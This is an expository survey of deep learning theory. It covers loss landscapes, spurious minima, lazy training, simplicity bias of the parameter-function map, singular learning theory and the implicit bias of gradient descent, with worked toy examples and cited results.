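Deep linear networks provably have no bad local minima under the squared loss. These networks have no rectifiers or other nonlinear units, so each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The whole network computes a linear function, but the loss is still non-convex in the weights because the matrices are multiplied together. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural networks and principal component analysis*, proved that every local minimum is global when there is one hidden layer. Kawaguchi (2016) extended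 this to any depth and width in *Deep learning without poor local minima*, and showed that every other critical point is a saddle.

We can check the theorem by hand for the two-weight network, whose loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Its derivatives, (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁, are both zero only where w₁w₂ = 1, which gives zero loss, or where both weights are zero, which is the saddle point described earlier. The curvature at the saddle point is −1 along the line w₁ = w₂ and +1 along w₁ = −w₂.

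A third weight makes the saddle much flatter. If L = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², all the second derivatives at the origin are zero, which makes the saddle degenerate. With all three weights equal to s, the loss is ½ − s³ + ½s⁶, which still falls as s increases from zero, but only at third order. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, two weights that both start at 0.001 take about 7 units of time to get close to the solution, while three take about 1,000. So descent can be very slow even when no local minimum is in the way.

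Linear networks are a limited guide, since they can't compute a parity or any other nonlinear function. Furman and colleagues object that studying linear networks can't show what makes a target hard to learn, because these networks can't compute any of the hard targets.

### Very wide networks

Networks with nonlinear units also have a convergence proof if they are wide enough. Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples, each the network's output minus the label, so that L = ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. Under gradient flow the weights change at the rate −Jᵀr, and so the errors obey

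dr/dt = −Kr, where K = JJᵀ.

K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j tells us how much a step that corrects the output on one of them changes the output on the other. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then

dL/dt = −rᵀKr ≤ −λ‖r‖² = −2λL, and therefore L(t) ≤ L(0) e^(−2λt).

The training loss falls exponentially to zero as long as λ stays above some fixed positive number. This requires at least as many weights as examples, since otherwise K has a zero eigenvalue. It also requires that K's smallest eigenvalue not shrink toward zero as the weights change.

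Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the kernel K stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved convergence at finite width for one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. If the output is scaled by 1/√m, the network can fit all the labels by moving each neuron's weights by an amount of order 1/√m. These small movements barely change K because it is an average over the neurons. The proof assumes that no two inputs are parallel and that the width is of order n⁶, where n is the number of training examples, so a thousand examples would require around 10^18 neurons. Later proofs reduced the required width to a lower power of n.

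This argument shows only that training reaches a global minimum before the weights move far enough to reach a bad minimum, so the landscape could still contain bad minima elsewhere. The argument also holds for any labels, including random ones, so it cannot explain why a network generalises.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) raised a more damaging objection in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They call this regime lazy training, because the network fits the data while its weights hardly move. They showed that it comes from the scale of the output and does not require great width. Suppose the two-weight network starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, and its output is measured relative to this starting point and multiplied by 100. To raise the output by 1, the product w₁w₂ needs to rise by only 0.01, which descent achieves by moving w₁ to about 1.004 and w₂ to about 0.508. In a larger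 network trained this way, the hidden units keep responding to the features set by their random starting weights, and training only recombines those features. In the paper's experiments, convolutional networks did worse on images when they were made to train lazily. The tangent-kernel proof therefore seems unlikely to describe what makes practical networks good.

With a different scaling, the features of a very wide network do change, and several groups have proved that training still reaches a global minimum in the limit of infinite width. These "mean-field" results don't give a width at which this starts to hold. However, even infinitely wide rectifier networks can converge to spurious minima if their starting weights are small enough, according to a proof by Boursier and Flammarion cited in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and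 Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025).

### Proven bad minima

At ordinary widths, bad minima exist even when a network of the same kind generated the labels. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2018) used one network, the teacher, to label random Gaussian inputs and trained a second, the student, to match it. Each network's output was the sum of its ReLU units' outputs. The loss was the population loss, which averages over all possible inputs, so the bad minima could not result from limited data. Safran and Shamir proved, with computer assistance, that bad minima exist when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 units. In their experiments, the chance of ending in one was high and grew with network size, the opposite of what the coin-flip count suggests. Giving the student slightly more units than the teacher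 greatly reduced that chance.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes these minima. Its equations track only the overlaps between the weight vectors of the two networks and are exact for any number of inputs. The bad minima fall into families according to how many student units point away from the teacher units they should match, and each family has its own level of loss. The correctly aligned units adjust to offset the error each reversed unit causes, and this cancels the gradient that would have turned the reversed unit around.

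Huang and colleagues followed 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 units:

| Reversed units at the end | Student with 17 units | Student with 18 units | Student with 19 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit raises the success rate from about one run in eight to more than half. It eliminates the family with a single reversed unit, but families with two or more remain. The figure for 19 units is uncertain, because in a second set of runs in the same paper, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum only 77.50 per cent of the time at that width, and 99.48 per cent when the output weights were trained too. The two sets agree closely at 17 units and roughly at 18.

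Noise in SGD gives only limited help in escaping a real local minimum. Huang and colleagues show that with a small enough learning rate, SGD on fresh data follows the same path as gradient flow to the same endpoint. With a larger learning rate, SGD can jump out. But under the usual approximation, which Furman and colleagues use, the waiting time scales roughly as e^(Δ/ε), where Δ is the height of the barrier and ε is the strength of the noise. This factor is about 22,000 when Δ is ten times ε, and about 5 × 10^21 when Δ is fifty times ε.

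### Why an extra neuron can open an exit

*Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 2000) describes a mechanism by which extra width turns minima into saddles. At a critical point of a small network, one hidden neuron can be split into two copies that both keep its incoming weights w and share its outgoing weight a in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. The wider network computes the same function for every λ, and each setting is again a critical point, so the original point becomes a line of critical points.

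Now move the copies apart in some direction u, the first by (1 − λ)ε and the second by −λε. To first order the two changes cancel. If the activation function σ is smooth, the second-order terms change the loss by

½ λ(1 − λ) ε² uᵀHu, where H = a Σ rₖ σ″(w·xₖ) xₖxₖᵀ,

and rₖ is the remaining error on training example k. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call this kind of matrix the inner Hessian. If H has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some direction u lowers the loss for every λ other than 0 and 1, so the old trap now has exits along the whole line. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the exits appear only when λ lies outside the interval from 0 to 1, and a minimum stays a minimum when λ lies inside it. If they are all negative, it is the other way round.

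Ding and colleagues classify these sets for any number of copies. Splitting a saddle produces only saddles. Splitting a minimum produces either saddles alone or a mixture of saddles and minima, apart from degenerate cases in which changing the neuron has no effect on the loss.

How often training still gets trapped depends on the network. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on a problem with two inputs. When the neurons had no bias (an adjustable constant added to the input sum), 10 to 30 per cent of runs ended on a stretch of minima created by duplicated neurons. Adding biases removed nearly all of these stretches.

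Splitting does not account for all the minima in a wider network, however. The remaining minima that Huang and colleagues found exist only in the wider network. They are not minima of the smaller network with an idle neuron added, so an analysis that starts from the smaller network's minima would miss them.

### Weight decay makes the requirement much larger

Most practical training uses weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Boursier and colleagues found that this penalty makes good minima harder to reach. They studied networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of m rectifiers, trained on n examples. They divided the space of weights into regions where each rectifier stays either on or off for each example, and asked how many regions contain a bad minimum.

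Karhadkar and colleagues showed earlier that, without weight decay, bad minima are confined to a small fraction of regions once the number of neurons m is somewhat above n/d, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. Boursier and colleagues prove that, with weight decay, nearly every region contains a global minimum and no bad one when m exceeds roughly the smaller of n^d and 2^n. For 100 examples with 10 inputs, the threshold is about 10 neurons without weight decay and 10^20 with it. Boursier and colleagues also use a set of perpendicular inputs to show that the larger threshold is sometimes necessary.

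Weight decay changes which solutions count as global minima. An overparameterised network can fit the data in a vast number of ways, and without the penalty all of them are global minima. With it, only the fits with the smallest weights qualify. One such fit uses at most n + 1 active neurons, each with a particular pattern of being on or off across the examples. A randomly chosen region is sure to contain this fit only if its m neurons include all of those patterns, which is likely only when m is very large.

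A bad minimum in this sense may do little harm. In one example, training from small weights ended at a solution that fitted the data with few neurons but larger weights than necessary. The theorem also counts regions equally, whatever their size, whereas a random start is more likely to fall in a large one. With Gaussian starting weights, the landscape was favourable at smaller widths for some kinds of data.

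### Channels that look like flat minima

Some apparent minima are channels along which the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, while some weights grow without limit. Martinelli and colleagues found these channels by integrating gradient flow very precisely. Along them, the incoming weights of two neurons approach each other while their outgoing weights diverge to plus and minus infinity.

Write the incoming weights as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, and the outgoing weights as c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the difference between the two neurons, divided by ε, turns into a derivative, and their combined output tends to

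c σ(w·x) + a (Δ·x) σ′(w·x).

The second term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate that opens and closes. Together, the two neurons can therefore compute a function that neither could compute alone. In one small example, two neurons had to fit a curve with a wiggle in the middle, and the best solution lay at the infinite end of a channel.

The excess loss shrinks like ε² and the slope along the channel like ε³. At that slope, reaching outgoing weights ten times larger takes about 10,000 times as long. Ordinary optimisers do not get that far, because the curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so it stalls once ε is of order √η. The run then appears to have settled in a flat minimum with finite weights.

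Martinelli and colleagues found channels in every data set they tried, starting from standard random weights, and found them more often when the target was rough. The final losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. An experimenter who counts each stalled run as a local minimum will therefore count too many, although when computing time is limited, a channel that descends very slowly is much the same as a minimum. The evidence comes from small networks, and Martinelli and colleagues have no general proof that a channel's minimum lies at infinity.

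### No bad minima, and still hard

Furman and colleagues found hard targets but no bad minima of a certain kind in tree tensor networks, which generalize deep linear networks from a chain to a tree. Each node holds an adjustable array of weights, uses it to combine the vectors from the nodes below, and passes the result up towards the root, which gives the answer. A node's output is linear in each incoming vector separately, as xy is linear in x and in y, but not in all of them together.

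With branches, the model can compute logical formulas in which each input appears once. If the vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents the bit 1, a node with two incoming vectors can hold the table for any logical gate, including XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. A tree of XOR gates computes a parity, so Kearns's theorem applies to this model too.

A target is realisable if some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. The main theorem is that, for every realisable target, any local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is a global minimum with zero loss. A minimum-norm point has the smallest sum of squared weights among all settings that compute the same function. For the two-weight network with product 1, (1, 1) is a minimum-norm point but (2, ½) is not. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem.

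The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it sounds. In the two-weight network, gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts with equal weights stays at minimum-norm points. Furman and colleagues prove the same for every tree, and they show that weight decay moves runs from other starting points towards minimum norm exponentially fast.

The theorem fails without the condition. Furman and colleagues give a tree with three leaves that has learned two of the three parts of its target, and whose root holds extra weights that have no effect yet. When the leaves start to learn the third part, these extra weights produce wrong outputs. For a small move, learning the third part lowers the loss in proportion to the cube of the move's size, while the wrong outputs raise it in proportion to the square. The loss therefore rises overall, and the point is a bad local minimum.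 Even so, a path that never goes uphill leads from any such point to a lower loss, though its first stretch may be long and flat, with no slope for gradient descent to follow.

So if minimum-norm traps do not exist even for parity, something else must slow training down. Take the tree for the parity of n bits, with n a power of two, and set every weight to ½. It then gives odd and even equal support whatever the input. This is a critical point, and the error that remains is itself a parity, which changes sign whenever any single bit flips. A bottom node that still has its original weights ignores the two bits it reads. The network's output then does not respond to those bits, and the change in output has zero correlation with the error. To make progress at leading order, descent must alter all n/2 bottom nodes and the root together. If the weights move a distance δ, each of these nodes contributes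 a factor of at most δ, and the loss satisfies

L(after the move) ≥ L(before) − C δ^(n/2 + 1), for some constant C.

Furman and colleagues call this a saddle of order at least n/2. For 32 bits, a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most C × 10^−17. In the linear case, a chain of 17 weights has a saddle of the same order, and gradient flow takes about 7 × 10^13 units of time to escape it if all the weights start at 0.1. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true order for parity is n − 2, which they have checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

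In this model, the loss landscape has no local minima for either easy or hard targets, so the absence of local minima guarantees less than many people hoped. Easy and hard targets may differ in how many parts of the network have to change together before the loss falls noticeably.

The result applies only to the population loss with squared error and a target the model can represent exactly, and the model is a surrogate that has no rectifiers and uses each input only once. Nobody has proved that these saddles make parity hard to learn. The calculation covers one critical point for the parity of all the bits, while the hardness theorem is about an unknown subset. Gradient noise might also make the escape faster than it is under gradient flow. Still, the long plateau and sudden drop in Barak and colleagues' sparse-parity runs are what one would expect from a slow escape from a flat saddle.

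## The case that good solutions fill most of the parameter space

Most functions that fit the training data predict new data badly, so a landscape without bad minima does not ensure good predictions. Some researchers think training finds good solutions because a simple function corresponds to far more weight settings than a complex one, so almost any search that fits the data finds a simple function. On this view, simple functions generalise because the patterns in real data are simple too.

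### Counting weight settings

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, put this in terms of the parameter-function map M, which takes each setting θ of the weights to the function the network then computes:

M: θ ↦ f_θ.

Random weights land on f with the prior probability P(f). For a noiseless training set S, the posterior is

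P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit S, which is also the chance that a random draw of weights gets every training example right.

We can count the settings by hand for a tiny network with two binary inputs and two hidden threshold units. As in Blum and Rivest's network, the output is 1 only if both hidden units are on. Each hidden unit switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, where the two weights can be −1, 0 or 1 and b can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That gives 36 settings per unit. Twelve of them keep the unit off for every input, twelve keep it on, and the other twelve each compute a different function. The whole network has 36², or 1,296, settings:

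| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Weight settings |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 760 |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 144 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 41 |
| x₁ but not x₂ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 41 |
| x₁ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 31 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 25 |
| Exactly one of x₁, x₂ (XOR) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| The nine other functions together | | 252 |

Suppose the training data are 00 → 0 and 01 → 0. Four functions fit: "always 0", "x₁ and x₂", "x₁ but not x₂", and "x₁". Of the 873 parameter settings that produce one of these functions, 760 produce "always 0", so its posterior probability is 760/873, or 87 per cent. Picking one of the four functions at random would give "always 0" only a quarter of the time.

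The same prior does badly if the true function is XOR. After the first three rows of the XOR table, only XOR, with 2 settings, and "x₁ or x₂", with 25, remain, so the network would predict the last row wrongly 93 per cent of the time. The exact counts depend on the network's design. For example, if the output were 1 when either hidden unit was on, the figures for "always 0" and "always 1" would swap.

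Mingard and colleagues cite a theorem about a single threshold unit without the constant b. Under weak conditions on the distribution of the weights, every possible number of 1s among its outputs is equally likely. With seven binary inputs, the number of 1s can be anything from 0 to 127, so each number has probability 1/128. Only one function has no 1s, so its prior is 1/128, which is also the combined prior of all the functions with sixty-four 1s.

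### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network of about 2,000 weights, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, and one binary output. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38), and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared.

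If all functions were equally likely, even 10^10 draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The function of rank r had a probability close to

1/(r ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89r),

a pattern known as Zipf's law. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1 per cent. If the pattern continues down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though nobody could draw enough samples to check. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

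Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The method splits the string into words, ending each word as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log₂ of the string's length (log₂ 128 = 7). An alternating string 0101… has three words (0, 1 and one long copy of what came before), so it scores 21. A constant string scores 7 by definition. All the functions with high probability had low complexity, and other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

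Information theory explains part of this pattern. Suppose a short program can compute the map M. The program can then work out the probability of every function and give each one a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits, with the shortest codewords for the likeliest functions. The program and the codeword together describe f, so the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) can't be much larger than −log₂ P(f). Rearranging gives

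P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c depends on the map but not on f. Since nobody can compute K(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound of the form 2^(−aK + b), with a measurable complexity K and two constants.

So although a complex function can't be likely, a simple one can still be rare. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five input bits. The function's outputs form a very regular string, 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 10^8 random draws. It checks whether the last two bits are equal, which is the opposite of XOR, and the toy network also has just two settings that produce it.

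The bound holds for any simple map, including the map from coefficients to high-degree polynomials, which can generalise very badly. The bound alone therefore can't explain what is special about neural networks. Networks would have to give high probability to more of the simple functions that matter in practice, and nobody has derived this for networks in general.

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies a discrete network whose structure matches logical formulas made of "and" clauses joined by "or", and shows that its prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas of this type. The parity of n bits needs 2^(n−1) clauses, or 64 for seven bits, even though a short program computes it. This suggests that the kind of simplicity a network's prior favours can be quite different from low Kolmogorov complexity.

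The prior also helps explain the puzzle of random labels. To estimate P(S) on image data, Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated their networks by infinitely wide ones, whose random outputs follow a Gaussian distribution that depends on the architecture. P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomised more of the labels. The weights that fit random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment therefore take up a tiny fraction of the parameter space, so a search that only has to fit true labels would hardly ever find them by chance.

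### Weakening the simplicity bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bias towards simple functions causes good generalisation or only accompanies it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, they varied the strength of the bias and measured how the error changed.

The experiments used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units. Tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1. The starting weights had a standard deviation of σ_w divided by the square root of the layer's width. When σ_w is below 1 and the units have no biases, each layer makes the responses to two different inputs more alike. When σ_w is above 1, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and physicists call the network chaotic. In the limit of infinite width, depth and σ_w, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin tosses. The 2023 version of the paper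 proves that all functions have the same prior probability in this limit.

Rectifier networks do not become chaotic in this way. If a rectifier network has no biases, doubling all its weights multiplies the output by a positive number, so the output keeps its sign and the classification doesn't change. In the experiments, the prior of rectifier networks barely changed with σ_w and looked much like the tanh prior at σ_w = 1.

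At σ_w = 8 the tanh networks still favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times likelier than the average function. But that wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−aK), then

total probability of complexity K ∝ 2^K · 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

With a = 1, the two exponentials cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. With a = 0.8, a complexity of 120 is about a million (2^20) times as likely as a complexity of 20. The σ_w = 1 networks were close to the a = 1 case, while the σ_w = 8 networks mostly produced complex functions.

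Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. The training set was consistent with 2^64 functions, and a learner that picked one at random would get half the test inputs wrong. For simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks did much better than both random picking and the σ_w = 8 networks. They usually found functions simpler than the target, whereas the σ_w = 8 networks found functions more complex than it. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both did badly on the most complex targets.

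In another test, they trained on 100 inputs and discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. Errors were lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the σ_w = 1 networks, which rarely found complex functions.

The prior and the data together predict these results fairly well. The data rule out a wrong function unless all its errors fall outside the training set. If a function is wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs, all its errors fall outside about one in 35 random training sets of 64. To have the same average posterior as the true function, it must have a prior about 35 times larger, which at a = 1 means that it is about five bits simpler. When Mingard and colleagues combined the two effects for functions grouped by complexity, they reproduced the main differences between the trained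 networks. Larger starting weights can also change the path of training, as the work on lazy training showed, but the calculation gives the right pattern without including that path.

The pattern was similar on images. Mingard and colleagues trained networks to perfect accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 images from CIFAR10. Larger σ_w and greater depth increased the error on new images. On the digits, the advantage of the smaller σ_w shrank when they randomised a quarter or half of the training labels. But these systems are too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so this evidence applies only by analogy with the Boolean case.

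No bias helps with every target. Averaged over all 2^128 functions of seven bits, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so a learner that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others. Parity is one such target in the 2023 experiments, and XOR is one in the toy network. A bias toward simple functions therefore explains why networks work in practice only if real data is simple. The published supplement offers some support for this, citing estimates that MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 dimensions, and that CIFAR10 pictures, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, vary along about 35.

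Too strong a bias would also be harmful, because the learner would rarely find a complex function when the data required one. In his thesis, Mingard argues that a prior that follows Zipf's law balances the two dangers. A flatter prior leaves a lasting error on new data, and a steeper one fails to fit many targets.

### Measuring volume with the learning coefficient

We can count settings when each weight can take only a few values, but with continuous weights we have to compare volumes. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as we tolerate less error.

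For weights a and b between −1 and 1, the loss a² + b² has a single minimum, at the origin, while the loss a²b² is zero along both axes. Up to a constant factor, a²b² is the loss of a network with output abx when the correct output is always 0.

The points where a² + b² is at most ε form a disc of area πε. The points where a²b² is at most ε form a region around the cross with area 2√ε · (2 + ln(1/ε)).

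| Tolerated loss ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

In general, the volume is approximately

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number that controls the logarithm. The disc has λ = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. A minimum with positive curvature in all N directions has λ = N/2, which is the value one would expect from counting weights. Redundant weights lower λ, so a network with a million weights can have a learning coefficient far below 500,000.

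The posterior weights volume against loss. Let L be the lowest average loss per example in some region of the weights, and let n be the number of examples. The factor e^(−nL) in the posterior penalises a high loss. Weights whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute little, so the volume that matters is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ). The region's total posterior weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking minus the natural logarithm gives the free energy,

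F ≈ nL + λ log n,

and the region with the lowest free energy dominates the posterior.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower per example than a simple one, but its learning coefficient is higher by 5. The complex solution has more posterior weight once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, which happens after about 4,200 examples. At 1,000 examples, 0.01n is 10 and 5 log n is 34.5, so the simple solution has about e^24.5, or 40 billion, times as much weight. At 10,000 examples, the values are 100 and 46, so the complex solution has about e^54 times as much weight. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one as data accumulate.

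### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard on simplicity bias, argues that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Its theorems describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, where classical theory already explains why any well-behaved learner generalises. The puzzle is why large networks do well with relatively little data. Skalse also objects that the theory guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's own prior, so we still need some other reason to think the prior suits the real world.

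His main example is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point f(1) = 1. The constant seems simpler, but the weights that produce x⁴ can vary more without changing the function. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, so this model would favour the more complex function.

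The example needs a correction. If there is enough data to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial, each coefficient adds ½ to λ, whether it is a single weight or a product of several. The extra factors in a product only multiply the volume by logarithms, as with a²b². Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2, and the volume for x⁴ is larger by a factor of only about (ln 1/ε)⁴.

A model with one weight illustrates Skalse's point more cleanly. Let f(x) = (1 − v³)x². The model equals x² at v = 0, where a small change in v alters the loss in proportion to v⁶, so λ = 1/6. It equals the zero function at v = 1, where λ = ½. The function x² therefore has the lower learning coefficient, although most people would call the zero function simpler.

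The mathematician Daniel Murfet was unsure about the polynomial but agreed that such models exist. He replied that the learning coefficient is meant to measure the information needed to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights within a particular model, not the length of the shortest program for a function. Ignoring logarithmic terms, halving the tolerated loss takes λ more bits. That amount naturally depends on the model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity leaves out the search.

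Murfet also distinguished two questions: how any overparameterised model can generalise, and why neural networks do so on natural data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, because in that theory generalisation depends on λ rather than the number of weights. He listed some remaining gaps, including the steps from infinite to finite data and from the Bayesian posterior to SGD.

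On neural networks in particular, he agreed that the theory is far from an answer. But he thinks it narrows the question, because the expected loss on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν is another constant, the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this is a real advance and said Murfet had stated his criticism exactly. He still expects to learn more from the parameter-function map.

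Another argument in their discussion links low learning coefficients to simple functions in neural networks. Suppose three hidden neurons are enough to compute the function behind the data, and the network has four. If the fourth neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. This freedom lowers λ, so a function that a small network can compute takes up more volume in a large one. Skalse thought this argument could probably be made into a proof under certain assumptions, such as that a small network generated the data.

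Skalse's objection seems right, but it also limits his own preferred explanation. P(f) depends on the architecture just as λ does, and the chaotic tanh networks show that a poor design can stop it from favouring simple functions. For the networks people use, the evidence that P(f) favours simple functions comes mostly from measurements on small systems.

### From the posterior to a trained network

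P(f), P(f | S) and the free energy all describe weights drawn at random, with or without conditioning on the data. Gradient descent instead follows the slope from one starting point, so its chance of reaching a region need not be proportional to the region's volume. For example, in the rectifier example, any descent that starts in the dead region stays there, however little posterior probability the region has.

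Valle Pérez and colleagues state the missing step as an informal assumption: "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." Uniformly here means in proportion to the prior over weights. They compared training with the posterior on a small Boolean network and found promising agreement, but said the assumption needed much more work.

Results from methods other than SGD also give indirect support. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that networks generalise when trained with other optimisers, including some that use no gradients, and that full gradient descent usually comes within a few per cent of SGD's performance. Mingard and colleagues report that Bayesian inference with infinitely wide networks, which doesn't use SGD, generalises nearly as well as trained networks of ordinary width.

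Mingard and colleagues conclude that the source of generalisation must be something more basic than SGD. But they do not claim the prior explains everything a trained network can do. SGD probably helps networks learn new features from the data, which infinitely wide networks of this kind cannot do. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias of the starting weights.

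## The case that the optimiser and its path choose the solution

Many solutions can fit the training data. Some researchers think that which one training finds depends mainly on where the optimiser starts and how it moves. On this view, whether gradient descent can reach a solution matters more than how much volume the solution occupies in parameter space.

### One equation with two unknowns

Take a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, whose input is (1, 2) and whose correct output is 5. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly. The loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is

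(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2).

The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) can only reach points of the form c(1, 2). Only one of these fits the data, because c + 4c = 5 requires c = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights pass through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) and approach (1, 2).

This solution, (1, 2), also has the smallest norm. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1), and because these two vectors are perpendicular, its squared norm is 5 + 5s², which is smallest at s = 0. The same proof applies to any number of weights and examples. The gradient is always a linear combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent from zero stays in the space they span, and that space contains exactly one solution, the one with the smallest norm.

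If descent starts at (3, 0) instead, it ends at (3.4, 0.8), because it never changes the component of the weights along (2, −1). Changing the rule for each step also changes the solution, even from the same start:

| Rule for each step | End point from (0, 0) | Prediction for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Change only the weight with the steepest slope | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
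| Change both weights by the same amount | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

All three solutions have zero training loss, but they give different predictions for the new input. The third rule is close to the early training steps of Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

In the linear case, however, gradient descent can match exact Bayesian inference. Suppose the starting weights come from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Gradient descent keeps their random component along (2, −1) and adjusts only the component along (1, 2) until the data fit, so the end point is exactly a random draw from the Bayesian posterior. The other two rules do not sample exactly from the posterior, and in a nonlinear network gradient descent generally doesn't either.

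### The maximum-margin theorem

Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss or its extension to several classes. For weights w, an input x and a label y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which approaches zero as y w·x grows but never reaches it. So if some weights classify every example correctly, no finite weights minimise the loss, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, although only their direction affects the classification.

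Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction descent chooses. For a linear classifier, a small enough step size and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The direction of the weights therefore approaches that of ŵ, which gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is largest. Nothing in the loss mentions this distance.

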